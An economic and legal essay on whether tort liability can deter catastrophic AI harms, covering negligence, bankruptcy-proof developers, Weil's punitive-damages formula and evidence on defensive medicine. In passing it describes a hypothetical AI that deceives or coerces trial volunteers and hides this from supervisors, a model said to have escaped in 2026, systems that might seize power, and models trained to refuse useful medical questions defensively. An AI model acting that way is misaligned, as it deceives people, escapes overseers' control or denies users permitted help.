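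Liability for catastrophic AI risks may well lead developers to favour paperwork over precautions, because jurors can check whether a company followed its written policy but would struggle to say whether its tests could have detected a rare danger. When OpenAI answered the suit over a teenager's suicide, it cited its published safety scorecard, which showed that the model had passed its tests, in a passage Ramakrishnan quotes. The scorecard reports actual testing, so it isn't pure paperwork, but it works as a defence only if jurors accept that a model that passed those tests was reasonably safe. Paperwork can also reduce the danger a little, for instance if having to sign a form makes an engineer look again.

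Courts could try to restore care by raising damages. If damages doubled, the developer that faces undiscerning courts would spend $20 million on care if it couldn't buy paperwork, but only $10 million if it could. Damages are already too high for the developer that faces discerning courts, and halving them would produce the right level of care.

The traditional advice is to multiply damages by one over the chance of having to pay. This works in the bolt manufacturer example because the manufacturer's care does not affect whether investigators trace an accident to its bolts. Calfee and Craswell show that when care does affect the chance of paying, and a negligent company pays for all the harm, the right multiplier is always smaller than the traditional multiplier and can be less than 1.

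### Paying only for the harm that care would have prevented

The legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady, whose argument Schwartz summarises, deny that uncertainty leads to too much care. Kahan imagines a cricket ground where a ten-foot fence is best for society but every court mistakenly requires eleven feet. If the owner builds a ten-foot fence and a ball crosses it at twenty feet and hits someone, an eleven-foot fence would not have stopped the ball, so the owner should not have to pay. He is liable only for balls that cross between ten and eleven feet. Stopping those balls costs more than the harm they do, so he builds the ten-foot fence and pays for that harm.

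The same reasoning removes the excess care in the worked example. If the developer paid only for accidents that the required care would have prevented, it would save just $2.5 million by raising its spending on care from $20 million to $30 million. The $12 million benefit of a better defence disappears, and the developer stops at $20 million. On this view, uncertainty can only reduce care.

Schwartz finds the argument persuasive in principle but thinks courts often ignore it when they can't tell which accidents more care would have prevented. Anyone can see how high a cricket ball flew, but it is much harder to tell whether a speeding driver would have hit the same pedestrian at a lower speed. Courts often make the driver pay for the whole injury. Most AI cases will resemble the speeding driver's, because nobody will know for certain whether another month of testing would have stopped the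 attack.

The rules on causation therefore affect how much care developers take, as well as who gets compensated. If courts allow the inference that carelessness caused the attack, as Judge Calabresi did in *Zuchowicz*, a developer that falls short of the legal standard can expect to pay for all the harm, so it has a strong reason to take more care than the courts are likely to require. If courts insist on strict proof, the developer will take too little care.

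Some precautions are also all-or-nothing, such as giving electricity companies early access to a model. Schwartz explains that legal errors then weaken the incentive to comply, because courts sometimes hold careful companies liable and clear careless ones, and a careful company cannot reduce its risk of being held liable by doing slightly more.

### Developers that doubt the danger

Suppose the developer in the example no longer knows the true chance of an accident, and believes it is a tenth of the real figure at every level of care. It then expects to pay at most $8 million in damages, even if it spends nothing on care and loses every case. The first step of care costs $10 million, so the developer takes none, however discerning the courts are. It doesn't buy the paperwork either, which would cost $5 million and save at most $4 million. Its lawyers will concentrate on the harms it does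 expect, such as injuries to chatbot users.

Weil concedes much of this on the AXRP podcast. He expects liability to make people who already worry about catastrophe more careful, but to have much less effect at a company like Meta, where Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, did not believe in the danger. He proposes requiring developers to buy insurance, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, also has to accept the risk.

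Delay also weakens deterrence. Suppose the developer would pay damages ten years from now, after an accident and a trial, and expects a 20% annual return on money it invests in its own growth today. A dollar of those damages is then worth about 16 cents to it now. At that discount, the developer that spent $30 million on care when it faced discerning courts would spend nothing on care and buy the paperwork instead.

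When developers are racing to release models, care can also cost far more than the safety team's budget. If an extra month of testing lets a rival launch first, the developer may lose customers it never wins back. Ramakrishnan cites several complaints alleging that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by one day, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. If that is true, the company cared more about launching a day ahead of Google than about the risk of being sued.

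### When other people get the benefits

Liability can also make a developer withhold a model that society would be better off having. The problem is worst under strict liability. Ramakrishnan objects that this rule makes a company pay all the costs of its activity even though it collects only part of the benefits.

Suppose the developer in the example has a model that would earn it $50 million before the costs of care and liability. Users and other people would gain a further $100 million beyond what they pay. If the developer spends $20 million on care, $35 million of expected harm remains, so releasing the model would leave society $95 million better off. Under strict liability, the developer's costs would be $55 million, more than it would earn, so it would hold the model back. Under negligence with a clear standard, it would pay only the $20 million for care, so it would release the model.

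Without the $100 million of outside benefits, releasing the model would make society $5 million worse off. Strict liability would then rightly prevent the release, while negligence would allow it. The case for negligence therefore depends on how large the outside benefits are. Ramakrishnan expects them to be very large, because he thinks foundation models are a general-purpose technology like computers or the internet.

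Shavell and Weil both suggest instead that the government keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer designs particular features. Suppose a user asks for code that would probably do good but could also help someone attack a third party. Even a heavily subsidised developer would have to pay for the attack, and it would get the subsidy whether or not its model wrote the code, so it would train the model to refuse. Only a subsidy for that kind of help would change the decision, and he doubts that any legislature will enact one.

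This argument is convincing for everyday features such as coding lessons, medical information and help with email, which millions of people find useful and criminals can occasionally exploit. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice can rob a crypto wallet, and hardly anyone would want the developer to pay for that theft. The argument is weaker for a model that can design new pathogens, because very few users need that ability and the possible harm is enormous.

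Ramakrishnan also admits that negligence can discourage useful releases, because courts make mistakes and even a successful defence costs money. A developer facing discerning courts might, for example, add refusals that do little for safety but would look good at a trial. Those refusals would be part of its $10 million of excess care, and the table leaves out the further harm to users who would lose access to useful answers.

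### Relaxing the assumptions

Calfee and Craswell's main model assumes that a company treats a 1% chance of losing $1 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 million. They show that a company that fears large losses more than this has a stronger incentive to take too much care, because winning in court is worth more to it. For the same reason, it would pay more for paperwork.

Companies have reasons besides fear to dislike vague standards. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, consider regulators that pursue the worst violations first. A company then gains nothing from exceeding the standard by a wide margin but pays heavily for missing it by a wide margin, so more uncertainty lowers its expected profits. Baker and Raskolnikov think this explains why large, well-advised companies will accept stricter rules if the rules are clear. Punitive damages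 could have a similar effect on AI developers, since juries award them for the worst conduct.

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, argue that a vague standard can be useful when some companies can take care at lower cost than others. Under a clear standard, many would do exactly what the law requires. Under a vague one, those with low costs do more, partly because extra care improves their odds of avoiding liability and partly because they assume that care is just as easy for everyone else and that courts will therefore expect it. The same tendency might lead to less care when the dispute is about risk, because a developer that thinks the danger is trivial may assume that jurors will agree.

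Many companies build products on a frontier developer's model, and the developer may be able to pass the cost of its liability on to them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that making the developer liable directly raises spending on safety but also lowers it by reducing the profits that fund it. In one version of the paper's economic model, the developer charges higher fees and nobody's investment in safety changes.

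People also sometimes obey the law even when doing so isn't in their interest. In a 2016 laboratory experiment by Theodore Eisenberg and Christoph Engel, discussed on the legal scholarship review site Jotwell, participants cut back on a risky activity merely because the experimenters had announced how much of it was socially desirable. *Laws and Norms* reports another experiment, in which participants could benefit themselves at the risk of harming strangers. Liability rules made them more considerate, and strict liability seemed to do so more than negligence. It is unclear how far these findings apply to companies under commercial pressure. A vague standard may also weaken this effect, because a developer that wants to obey the law cannot work out from the words "reasonable care" how many tests to run.

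Economic theory alone cannot show which effect is stronger in practice. Schwartz complained in 1998 that there was no evidence on how often courts set the standard too high or too low, or on how defendants respond. The worked example also assumes that the developer could pay the full $1 billion, but the attack on the power grid would cost ten times as much.

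## Can liability deter a harm larger than the company?

When a court orders a company to pay more than it owns, the company goes bankrupt and its victims share whatever is left. The owners lose the whole company whether the bill exceeds its assets by a little or a lot. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay in full judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who treats liability of $100,000 exactly like liability of $30,000.

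A company under strict liability normally minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. If its assets *y* are smaller than the harm, it minimizes *x + p(x)y* instead, so the size of the harm no longer affects how much care it takes. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, because it has only $100 million to lose. Once the plant is running, the utility may also spend too little on safety. Shavell shows that strict liability leads a company to take no care if its assets are small enough.

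### Three safety regimes

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. For each regime, the table shows its cost plus the expected loss, first for a developer under strict liability and then for society. The lowest totals are in bold.

| Safety regime | Cost ($ millions) | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total ($ millions) | Society's total ($ millions) |
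|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | **60** | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | **400** |

The developer picks the basic regime. Moving up to the advanced one would cost it another $40 million and prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but the developer would have paid only $25 million of that. It would make the same choice even if the catastrophe were ten times as large.

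On these figures, strict liability would lead a developer to choose the comprehensive regime once its assets passed $37.5 billion, well short of the full $200 billion. Google's parent company easily exceeds that threshold. Strict liability works much less well for smaller developers, and for precautions that cost more or reduce the risk by less.

Liability is also worse at encouraging precautions that limit the damage. Ramakrishnan compares two ways of releasing a model, one with a 1% chance of destroying $1 trillion of property and the other with a 1% chance of destroying $5 trillion. If the developer owns less than $1 trillion and the more destructive release is more profitable, strict liability gives it no reason to choose the less destructive one. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003) reach the same result more generally in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*.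 Navigation equipment makes a shipwreck less likely, while lifeboats make it less deadly. An owner who would be bankrupt after any shipwreck saves nothing by carrying lifeboats, but might even buy more navigation equipment than is worthwhile, because each wreck without lifeboats costs so much. Similarly, an AI developer might try hard to stop attackers from using its model but spend nothing on containing an attack once it had begun.

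### Does negligence do better?

Under strict liability, the developer in the table can reduce its chance of bankruptcy but can't remove it. Under negligence, a developer that takes enough care owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. If courts reliably required the advanced regime, the developer would adopt it, because it costs $50 million, while the basic regime costs $60 million including the risk of bankruptcy. Shavell and Ramakrishnan both count this as an advantage of negligence.

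The advantage is limited, however. If courts required the comprehensive regime, as they should under the Hand formula, compliance would cost $200 million, and the developer would rather keep the basic regime and risk bankruptcy. Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, conclude that courts get more care from such a company by setting a lower standard. In this example, the developer would not comply with any standard that costs more than $60 million to meet. But setting lower standards for poorer companies would also reward a developer for putting its most dangerous model in a subsidiary with few assets.

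Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives his developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regime, depending on how well courts track the reduction in risk. But the incentive can't be large enough to justify the comprehensive regime, which costs $190 million more than the basic one. A developer with the basic regime expects to lose $50 million to liability, so even complete immunity is worth only that much to it. It would need about $30 billion in assets before a clear negligence standard made the comprehensive regime worth adopting, only somewhat less than the $37.5 billion it would need under strict liability.

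Court errors weaken the incentive further. Even if courts always found the basic regime negligent, the developer would upgrade to the advanced one only if it expected to be cleared more than 60% of the time. A real catastrophe would probably lead to thousands of suits in many states, and the developer would have to win almost everywhere, because losing cases that covered just 2.5% of the harm would make it insolvent. Even a developer that was certain to win would not adopt the advanced regime if defending all the suits cost more than $2 billion.

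A negligence rule can also encourage defensive paperwork. Suppose $5 million of documents would halve the chance that a developer with the basic regime is found negligent. The basic regime plus the documents would cost $40 million, including the risk of bankruptcy, less than the $50 million cost of the advanced regime. Under strict liability, documenting its care would not help the developer avoid paying compensation.

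Ramakrishnan argues that lawyers and compliance staff would have more influence inside a company under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, the general counsel can tell the chief executive that following best practices on testing and safeguards offers some protection against ruin. Under strict liability, decisions would fall to businesspeople and programmers who may be less sensitive to the risks. This is plausible, but the same lawyer may recommend paperwork instead of safeguards.

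*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money, as it usually does for companies. One reason, which Ganuza and Gomez describe in their review of earlier work, is that victims can't seize money the company has already spent on care. This effect is tiny for rare catastrophes, because if the chance of bankruptcy is 1%, a dollar of care still effectively costs the developer 99 cents.

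### Gambling for resurrection

A developer that already expects to go bankrupt when it chooses its safeguards has even less reason to be careful than a solvent one, and may take risks it would otherwise refuse. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and is about to lose lawsuits worth $6 billion. If it does nothing, its shareholders get nothing. It could rush out a new model that has a one-in-four chance of earning $3 billion and a three-in-four chance of losing $2 billion, for an average loss of $750 million. If the model succeeds, the company can pay the $6 billion and keep $2 billion. If it fails, the shareholders are no worse off. The bet is therefore worth $500 million to the shareholders on average, and it costs the plaintiffs an average of $1.25 billion. If the rushed model might also injure new victims, the shareholders would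 not pay for those injuries either.

The evidence on how companies behave is mixed. Akey and Appel studied industrial pollution and concluded that limited liability creates moral hazard, where people take more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. Corporate law generally protects parent companies as well as individual shareholders from a company's debts, so a rich parent can own a risky subsidiary without putting all its assets at stake.

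In *Growing out of trouble*, Gormley and Matsa studied companies whose workers had been exposed to chemicals that scientists had newly identified as carcinogens. The weakest of these companies tended to buy large, unrelated businesses that brought in a lot of cash, rather than take wilder risks as gambling for resurrection would predict. Share prices fell when the companies announced the purchases, and the researchers think managers were mainly protecting themselves, because they could lose their jobs and much of their wealth if the company failed.

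This suggests that managers' fear of failure can outweigh shareholders' interest in a gamble. But buying an unrelated business is defensive, because it doesn't protect workers from a carcinogen. It may still have a good side effect, since a company with more assets can compensate more victims and has more to lose from the next accident.

### Putting more money at stake

To deal with companies that have too little to lose, Shavell considers letting only those with a minimum level of assets carry on a dangerous activity. He points out that this would shut out some companies that should be allowed to operate. For example, a chemical plant might be capable of causing $2 million of harm while its expected harm is only $100,000. A company willing to pay the $100,000 would still have to close if it had less than $2 million in assets. Shavell also discusses compulsory insurance, direct safety regulation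 and criminal penalties, which may deter managers who fear prison even when their company has nothing left to lose.

Courts could also hold a parent company liable for harm its subsidiary causes, which would give the parent a reason to supervise the subsidiary. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would extend liability to competitors by making frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them couldn't pay. It is modeled on the state guaranty associations that cover claims when an American insurer fails.

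Suppose five developers with $5 billion each are jointly liable for the catastrophe in the table. A careless developer still can't lose more than its own $5 billion, so its incentives stay the same. But the five together have $25 billion at risk, so as a group they would want the careless developer to adopt the advanced regime. Including expected liability, that regime would cost them $175 million, compared with $260 million for the basic one. The proposal would therefore help only if the other four could inspect their rival's safeguards and put pressure on it. Even then, they would not want it to adopt the comprehensive regime, because the $25 billion they could lose is far less than the $200 billion harm.

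### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

Another approach is to collect the money after smaller accidents, while the company can still pay. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest examine a version in which companies pay the average harm after every accident. Suppose nine accidents in ten do $100 million of harm and the tenth does $20 billion. A developer with $5 billion would ordinarily pay an average of $590 million per accident, because it could pay only $5 billion after the largest one. If it paid the average harm of $2.09 billion each time, it would bear the whole cost. But it would pay the same amount after a small accident as after a large one, so liability would give it no reason to limit the damage.

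In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil takes the idea further. He would make companies pay for catastrophes that have not happened, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse.

He first separates harms that a court could make a company pay for from harms that it couldn't. The second group includes human extinction and disasters that leave no working courts, but also any harm too expensive for the company and its insurers to cover. On AXRP, he said that current insurance policies cover at most about $10 billion, and suggested starting with a low threshold for what counts as too expensive. If a company proved that it could insure itself for $100 billion, ordinary damages would cover harms up to that amount, and punitive damages would address only the risk of greater harm.

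*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) illustrates the smaller accident with a company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The company pays $10 million in compensation, but it had released a system that would deceive people for its own ends, and it could not have been confident that the consequences would be so limited.

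The jury then estimates how large the catastrophic risk was when the company deployed the system. Suppose it finds a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, which the company pays as punitive damages, divided among the hundred victims. Each gets $20 million on top of the $100,000.

Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

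*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

*S* is the punitive award to one plaintiff. *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, $2 billion in the example. *CP* is the plaintiff's compensation, and *CT* is the total expected harm the company could be made to pay for. *CP / CT* is therefore the plaintiff's share, which is one hundredth here.

*EP* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *EP* is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average of *EP* across all compensable injuries. In the clinical trial, every plaintiff's injury is equally connected to the catastrophic risk, so *EP / EA* is 1 and the formula gives $20 million.

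Now suppose the system deceived only 50 of the participants, while the other 50 were injured because it miscalculated their doses. Teaching it to calculate doses would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so *EP* might be 0.2 for the plaintiffs injured by dosing errors and 1 for the deceived ones, an average of 0.6. The deceived participants would then get about $33 million each and the others about $7 million. The total is still $2 billion, but the company now has a stronger reason to prevent the deception than the dosing errors.

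### If no small accident comes first

Weil's proposal depends on warning accidents, which reveal a larger danger but cause harm small enough for the company to pay for. Weil acknowledges that a company confident of avoiding such accidents could still take too much catastrophic risk.

Applying his rule to Ramakrishnan's developer shows the danger. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $2 billion under the basic regime, $1 billion under the advanced one and $200 million under the comprehensive one. Suppose a jury would award the expected harm under the developer's regime as punitive damages after a small warning accident, and that the regime doesn't affect the chance of such an accident. The table shows the developer's total cost in millions of dollars, ignoring compensation for the warning accident and the slight chance that both it and the catastrophe happen.

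| Chance of a warning accident | Basic regime | Advanced regime | Comprehensive regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **60** | 75 | 205 |
| 1% | **80** | 85 | 207 |
| 10% | 260 | **175** | 225 |
| 50% | 1,060 | 575 | **305** |

Weil's rule works well if the chance of a warning accident is 50%. If the chance is only 1%, the developer is in the same position as under the basic regime.

The formula could correct for this, but Weil is inconsistent about one of its terms. He defines *CT* as the harm that the company should have expected to cause, but suggests that courts calculate it by adding up the harm that the system actually did. If the clinical trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong, the expected compensable harm was $1 million, not $10 million. Dividing by the smaller number raises each award from $20 million to $200 million, and the total to $20 billion. This total is right for deterrence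 because a 10% chance of paying it is an expected payment of $2 billion, which equals the expected catastrophic harm.

But a developer with $5 billion can't pay $20 billion, so the judgment-proof problem applies to the smaller case too. An award that large would also push the company toward gambling for resurrection. However the jury calculates damages, the developer's expected payment can't exceed its assets multiplied by the chance of a warning accident. With the larger awards, the developer in the table would choose the comprehensive regime if that chance were 10%, but it would still choose the basic one if the chance were 1%.

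Weil replied on AXRP that the accidents don't have to happen, as long as companies expect that they probably would. If the threat of enormous awards makes developers careful enough, no one may ever have to pay. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that a very capable system would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil answered that some dangerous systems might care only about a narrow task and not mind being caught, and that others might try to seize power and fail. He agreed that governments would need other policies for dangers unlikely to give any warning.

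This objection is more serious for some dangers than for others. Criminals who use AI to attack power grids would probably hit some small utilities first, and a monitoring system that stops small attacks should stop many large ones. The OpenAI model that escaped in July 2026 may be the nearest real example of the kind of case Weil has in mind, but a system that behaved perfectly until it could do irreversible damage would leave nobody to sue.

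### Preventing the warning instead of the disaster

A developer might also try to prevent warning accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose it faces a 50% chance of a warning accident and can buy a $20 million filter that cuts the chance to 1% but doesn't change the catastrophic risk. The filter and the basic regime together would cost it $100 million, including expected damages, compared with $305 million for the comprehensive regime, so it buys the filter. The public then has fewer small accidents but loses most of its protection against a catastrophe.

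Weil said on AXRP that he worries companies might prevent the compensable accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. The *EP / EA* part of the formula is meant to address this by putting most of the damages on accidents that a company can't cheaply prevent without also reducing that risk. A company that taught its system to calculate doses would avoid little of the punitive award, because the system would still be deceptive. Weil also argues that reducing the compensable harm doesn't lower the expected punitive damages unless the company eliminates that harm completely, since the remaining victims would divide the same total.

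The weighting should help where the same flaw causes both small and large accidents, but not if the developer finds a cheap way to suppress every kind of small accident, because the formula only divides the total among the plaintiffs who sue. The argument about remaining victims has a similar weakness. It assumes either that there will always be some victims or that awards grow as accidents become rarer, and awards can't grow beyond what the developer owns. A filter that stopped a system from deceiving people in clinical trials, but not when more was at stake, would still be worth its cost to the developer.

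### Putting a number on the risk

The jury in the clinical trial case had to find that the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe was 0.2%. If the experts were as divided as those in the power-grid example, one group would put the chance at 1% and the other at one in a million, so the punitive damages could be $10 billion or $1 million.

Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of how large the risk is, even if nobody writes it down. A regulator has to decide how strict to be before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury knows how a particular system failed. He suggests that testing organisations examine specific routes to catastrophe. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the system could follow it and the chance that it would do so if it could. They would then multiply these chances by the harm and add up the results for all the routes. The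 total would be a minimum figure for *N*, since the testers won't have thought of every route.

Weil is right that regulators face the same difficulty, but he overstates the jury's advantage. He wants the estimate to reflect what a reasonable company would have believed when it deployed the system, and says the accident should not lead testers to raise their probabilities. They can use the accident to decide which dangers to examine, and perhaps to judge what the company should have noticed. Beyond that, the jury is supposed to ignore what the accident revealed, even though that information is its advantage over the regulator.

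Contrary to his assumption, juries' random errors also don't cancel out when some awards are more than the company can pay. If half of all juries would award $10 billion and the other half $1 million, the average award is about $5 billion, but a developer with $5 billion would pay only about $2.5 billion on average.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a more mechanical rule, under which punitive damages would rise with the number of warning signs present from a fixed list. Weil told AXRP that this rule seemed arbitrary because it weights every sign equally, and that juries would still have a lot of discretion because many of the signs are matters of degree. He would welcome a simpler formula if someone could find one that tracked the risk well, and a legislature could then require juries to use it.

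### The limits on punitive awards

American courts could not easily adopt the proposal under current law. They generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil expects plaintiffs will be unable to prove in most cases of AI harm. They are also reluctant, for constitutional reasons, to let punitive damages greatly exceed compensation, and in the clinical trial the ratio is 200 to 1.

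Weil thinks neither limit makes sense if the purpose of punitive damages is deterrence, because a company that is neither malicious nor reckless can still create a large risk that it will never pay for. But he told AXRP that judges were unlikely to agree. Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, had argued decades earlier that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability, and the courts had not adopted their approach. Many lawyers think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, so punishing a company that was only slightly careless, or not careless at all, seems wrong to them.

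State legislatures could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness by statute. The constitutional limit would remain, though Weil thinks a statute might address much of the concern behind it by giving companies fair warning of what they could owe. A statute could also send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, so that someone with a $100,000 injury would not collect the full $20 million. And it could announce the rule before the first accident, while a court has to wait for a case that arises after the developer has chosen its safeguards.

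## Do doctors who can be sued practise more safely or only more defensively?

Much of the evidence on how people respond to the threat of a negligence suit comes from American medicine. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that 31% of American doctors have ever faced a malpractice suit. More than 70% of those suits end without a payment, but even a doctor who pays nothing loses time and perhaps some reputation. If this threat makes doctors careful, they should injure fewer patients where they are easier to sue, whereas if it only makes them defensive, they should treat patients differently there without making them any safer.

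### Extra tests and avoided patients

Positive defensive medicine is extra care of little value, such as a brain scan for an ordinary headache, which a doctor orders so that nobody can later accuse her of missing something. It wastes money and can make other patients wait longer. Negative defensive medicine means avoiding risky patients or procedures, as when an obstetrician stops delivering babies, and it can leave people without a treatment they need. An AI developer does something like the first when it runs useless tests so that its lawyers have them on file, and something like the second when it trains its model to refuse questions about medicine doses.

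The easiest way to measure defensive medicine is to ask doctors about it. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error*, a review of doctors' mental health, cites a survey of 282 doctors who had recently faced claims. About 36% said they had responded by ordering more tests, 22% by avoiding certain patients and 20% by avoiding certain procedures.

Answers like these don't show how often doctors do such things, or whether the extra tests were useless. Congress's auditors made this complaint in 2003 about surveys by two medical associations, which only 10% to 15% of doctors had answered, according to *The Defensive Medicine Myth*. That page comes from the Center for Justice & Democracy, a group that campaigns against limits on lawsuits. Doctors who want such limits also have a reason to blame their extra tests on lawsuits. Even an honest doctor may not know why she ordered a scan, since it also earns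 her money and she likes to be thorough.

Politicians use widely varying estimates of the cost of defensive medicine. In 2010 the Republican congressman Tom Price, citing the polling company Gallup, suggested that it might account for 26% of American health spending, or $650 billion a year. A few months earlier, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had predicted that a national package of limits on liability would cut medical costs by only 0.3% by reducing defensive medicine. *The Surprising Relevance of Medical Malpractice Law* (Frakes, 2015) cites both figures. They measure different things, because the package would have weakened liability without abolishing it, but we can't learn from a survey which is closer to the truth.

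### What happened when states capped damages

Changes in the law provide better evidence. Many states have capped the damages that a malpractice victim can collect for pain and suffering, often after a sharp rise in doctors' insurance premiums. A cap makes claims less valuable, so fewer patients sue. Researchers can then compare how medicine changed in those states with how it changed in states without a new cap. Suppose spending per patient rose by 12% in the first group and 18% in the second. Researchers would estimate that the caps reduced spending growth by six percentage points. This estimate assumes that spending would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the new caps, which is uncertain but more plausible than assuming that the groups were alike to begin with.

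Kessler and McClellan made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996). They studied patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990 under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Caps and other direct limits on liability reduced medical spending on these patients by 5% to 9%, without substantial effects on deaths or complications.

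In *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, a later summary of this work, Kessler (1999) adds that the savings were greater for patients with the milder form of heart disease. We would expect to find defensive medicine among these patients, because a doctor has more choice about how intensively to treat someone who is less ill. The extra care that liability induced cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who was still alive a year later. That is expensive, but whether it makes the care defensive depends on how much longer those patients lived and how much a year of life is worth.

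The result has held up only partly. The CBO also found that limits on liability reduced Medicare's hospital spending, by 5.2%. But Medicare had changed how it paid hospitals in 1984, and when the CBO accounted for hospital prices before the change, the reduction shrank to 1.6%, too small to distinguish from chance. Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black (2017) describe this check in a draft of their study of newer caps, *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine*.

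In a draft of a study published in 2019, Moghtaderi and colleagues compared nine states that adopted caps on malpractice damages between 2002 and 2005 with 20 states that had none, using the records of about two million Medicare patients a year. They estimated that cardiac stress tests, in which doctors monitor the heart while it works hard, became about 4% to 6% more common after the caps. CT and MRI scans probably increased too, and combined spending on laboratory tests and radiology rose by 4% to 5%. Testing should have fallen if doctors had been ordering tests out of fear of being sued. Invasive heart procedures did not increase and may have become less common. They found no effect on deaths.

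These results make more sense if caps reduce both kinds of defensive medicine. A doctor who is less afraid of a lawsuit may order fewer pointless tests but also accept riskier patients, who need more tests. In a companion study, doctors examined about as many people for heart disease after the caps as before. But they more often started with a stress test instead of threading a catheter into the heart, and they were less likely to follow a stress test with a catheter. They seemed more willing to accept an uncertain result. If so, doctors had been defensive in which tests they chose before the caps, and someone who counted only stress tests would have wrongly concluded that liability had made them test too little.

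### Patients who cannot sue

Caps only weaken liability, but some American patients can't sue at all. Active-duty military personnel have no right to sue for malpractice if military doctors treat them on a base. Their families and retired personnel can sue over treatment there, and everyone in the military's health insurance programme can sue over treatment in a civilian hospital.

Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences in *Defensive Medicine* to estimate what happens without liability. Suppressing other details, a hypothetical example shows the method. If hospital care for active-duty patients cost 8% less on bases than elsewhere, and care for family members cost 3% less, the remaining 5% would be the effect of immunity. Family members can sue in both places, so their 3% would have to come from other differences between the hospitals. Frakes and Gruber also looked at what happened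 when military hospitals closed, which forced many active-duty patients to move to hospitals they could sue.

*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that both methods put the difference in spending at about 5%. The data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, but the study examined only hospital inpatients. Patients who could not sue received 22% less diagnostic testing, and the study found no measurable increase in their risk of dying or returning to hospital.

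This is the best evidence that positive defensive medicine exists, because it compares having liability with having none. It also limits how large the problem can be, at least in hospitals like these. If abolishing liability saves 5% of inpatient spending, defensive medicine is unlikely to account for a quarter of all health spending. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely than others to be salaried, and active-duty patients are healthier than average, so the effect might be different in ordinary hospitals.

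### Why the studies disagree

Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on limits to malpractice liability. They gave more weight to studies that follow changes over time than to those that compare states in a single year. Caps on damages for pain and suffering usually reduced the amount of care in areas other than obstetrics and diagnostic testing. In three of the better studies, doctors performed fewer procedures to open or bypass blocked arteries, or prescribed fewer antibiotics. Patients generally did no worse by the measures available, and the antibiotics study found no rise in hospital admissions that antibiotics could have prevented. Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that some of the earlier care must have been defensive.

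But they found no clear effect on diagnostic tests, which many people consider the most obvious form of defensive medicine. In obstetrics, they counted ten findings that limits on liability reduced intensive procedures such as caesarean sections, ten that the limits increased them and 30 of no detectable effect. Two studies found fewer caesareans after caps among women whose pregnancies were not high-risk. That is a better test, because caesareans are usually appropriate in high-risk pregnancies.

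Frakes offers an explanation for this pattern. He complains that researchers write about malpractice "pressure" without asking what it pushes doctors to do. Patients can sue over a bad operation or over a failure to operate, so fear of lawsuits doesn't always favour more surgery. American doctors also usually earn more by doing more, so they have already treated the people who would benefit most, and the next candidate for surgery is fairly healthy. Operating on that patient may create more legal risk than it removes. But a scan rarely hurts anyone, so the main legal risk is in not ordering one.

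This fits the military results, in which immunity reduced testing far more than overall spending, but it fits the newer caps less well, since testing rose after states adopted them. The results may differ because immunity removes doctors' exposure to lawsuits, while a cap leaves much of it, including the unpleasantness of being sued.

There is also some evidence of negative defensive medicine. Several studies found that states attracted or kept more doctors after adopting caps, although others found no change. One study found that the number of doctors increased in specialties that face many lawsuits but not in those that face few, as one would expect if liability had been driving doctors away.

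The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in limiting malpractice suits, helped fund the review. That is a reason to check the review's judgments carefully, especially how it interprets studies that found no effect. The review treats the absence of clearly worse outcomes as a sign that the lost care had little value, but a study can miss real harm if it has too little data.

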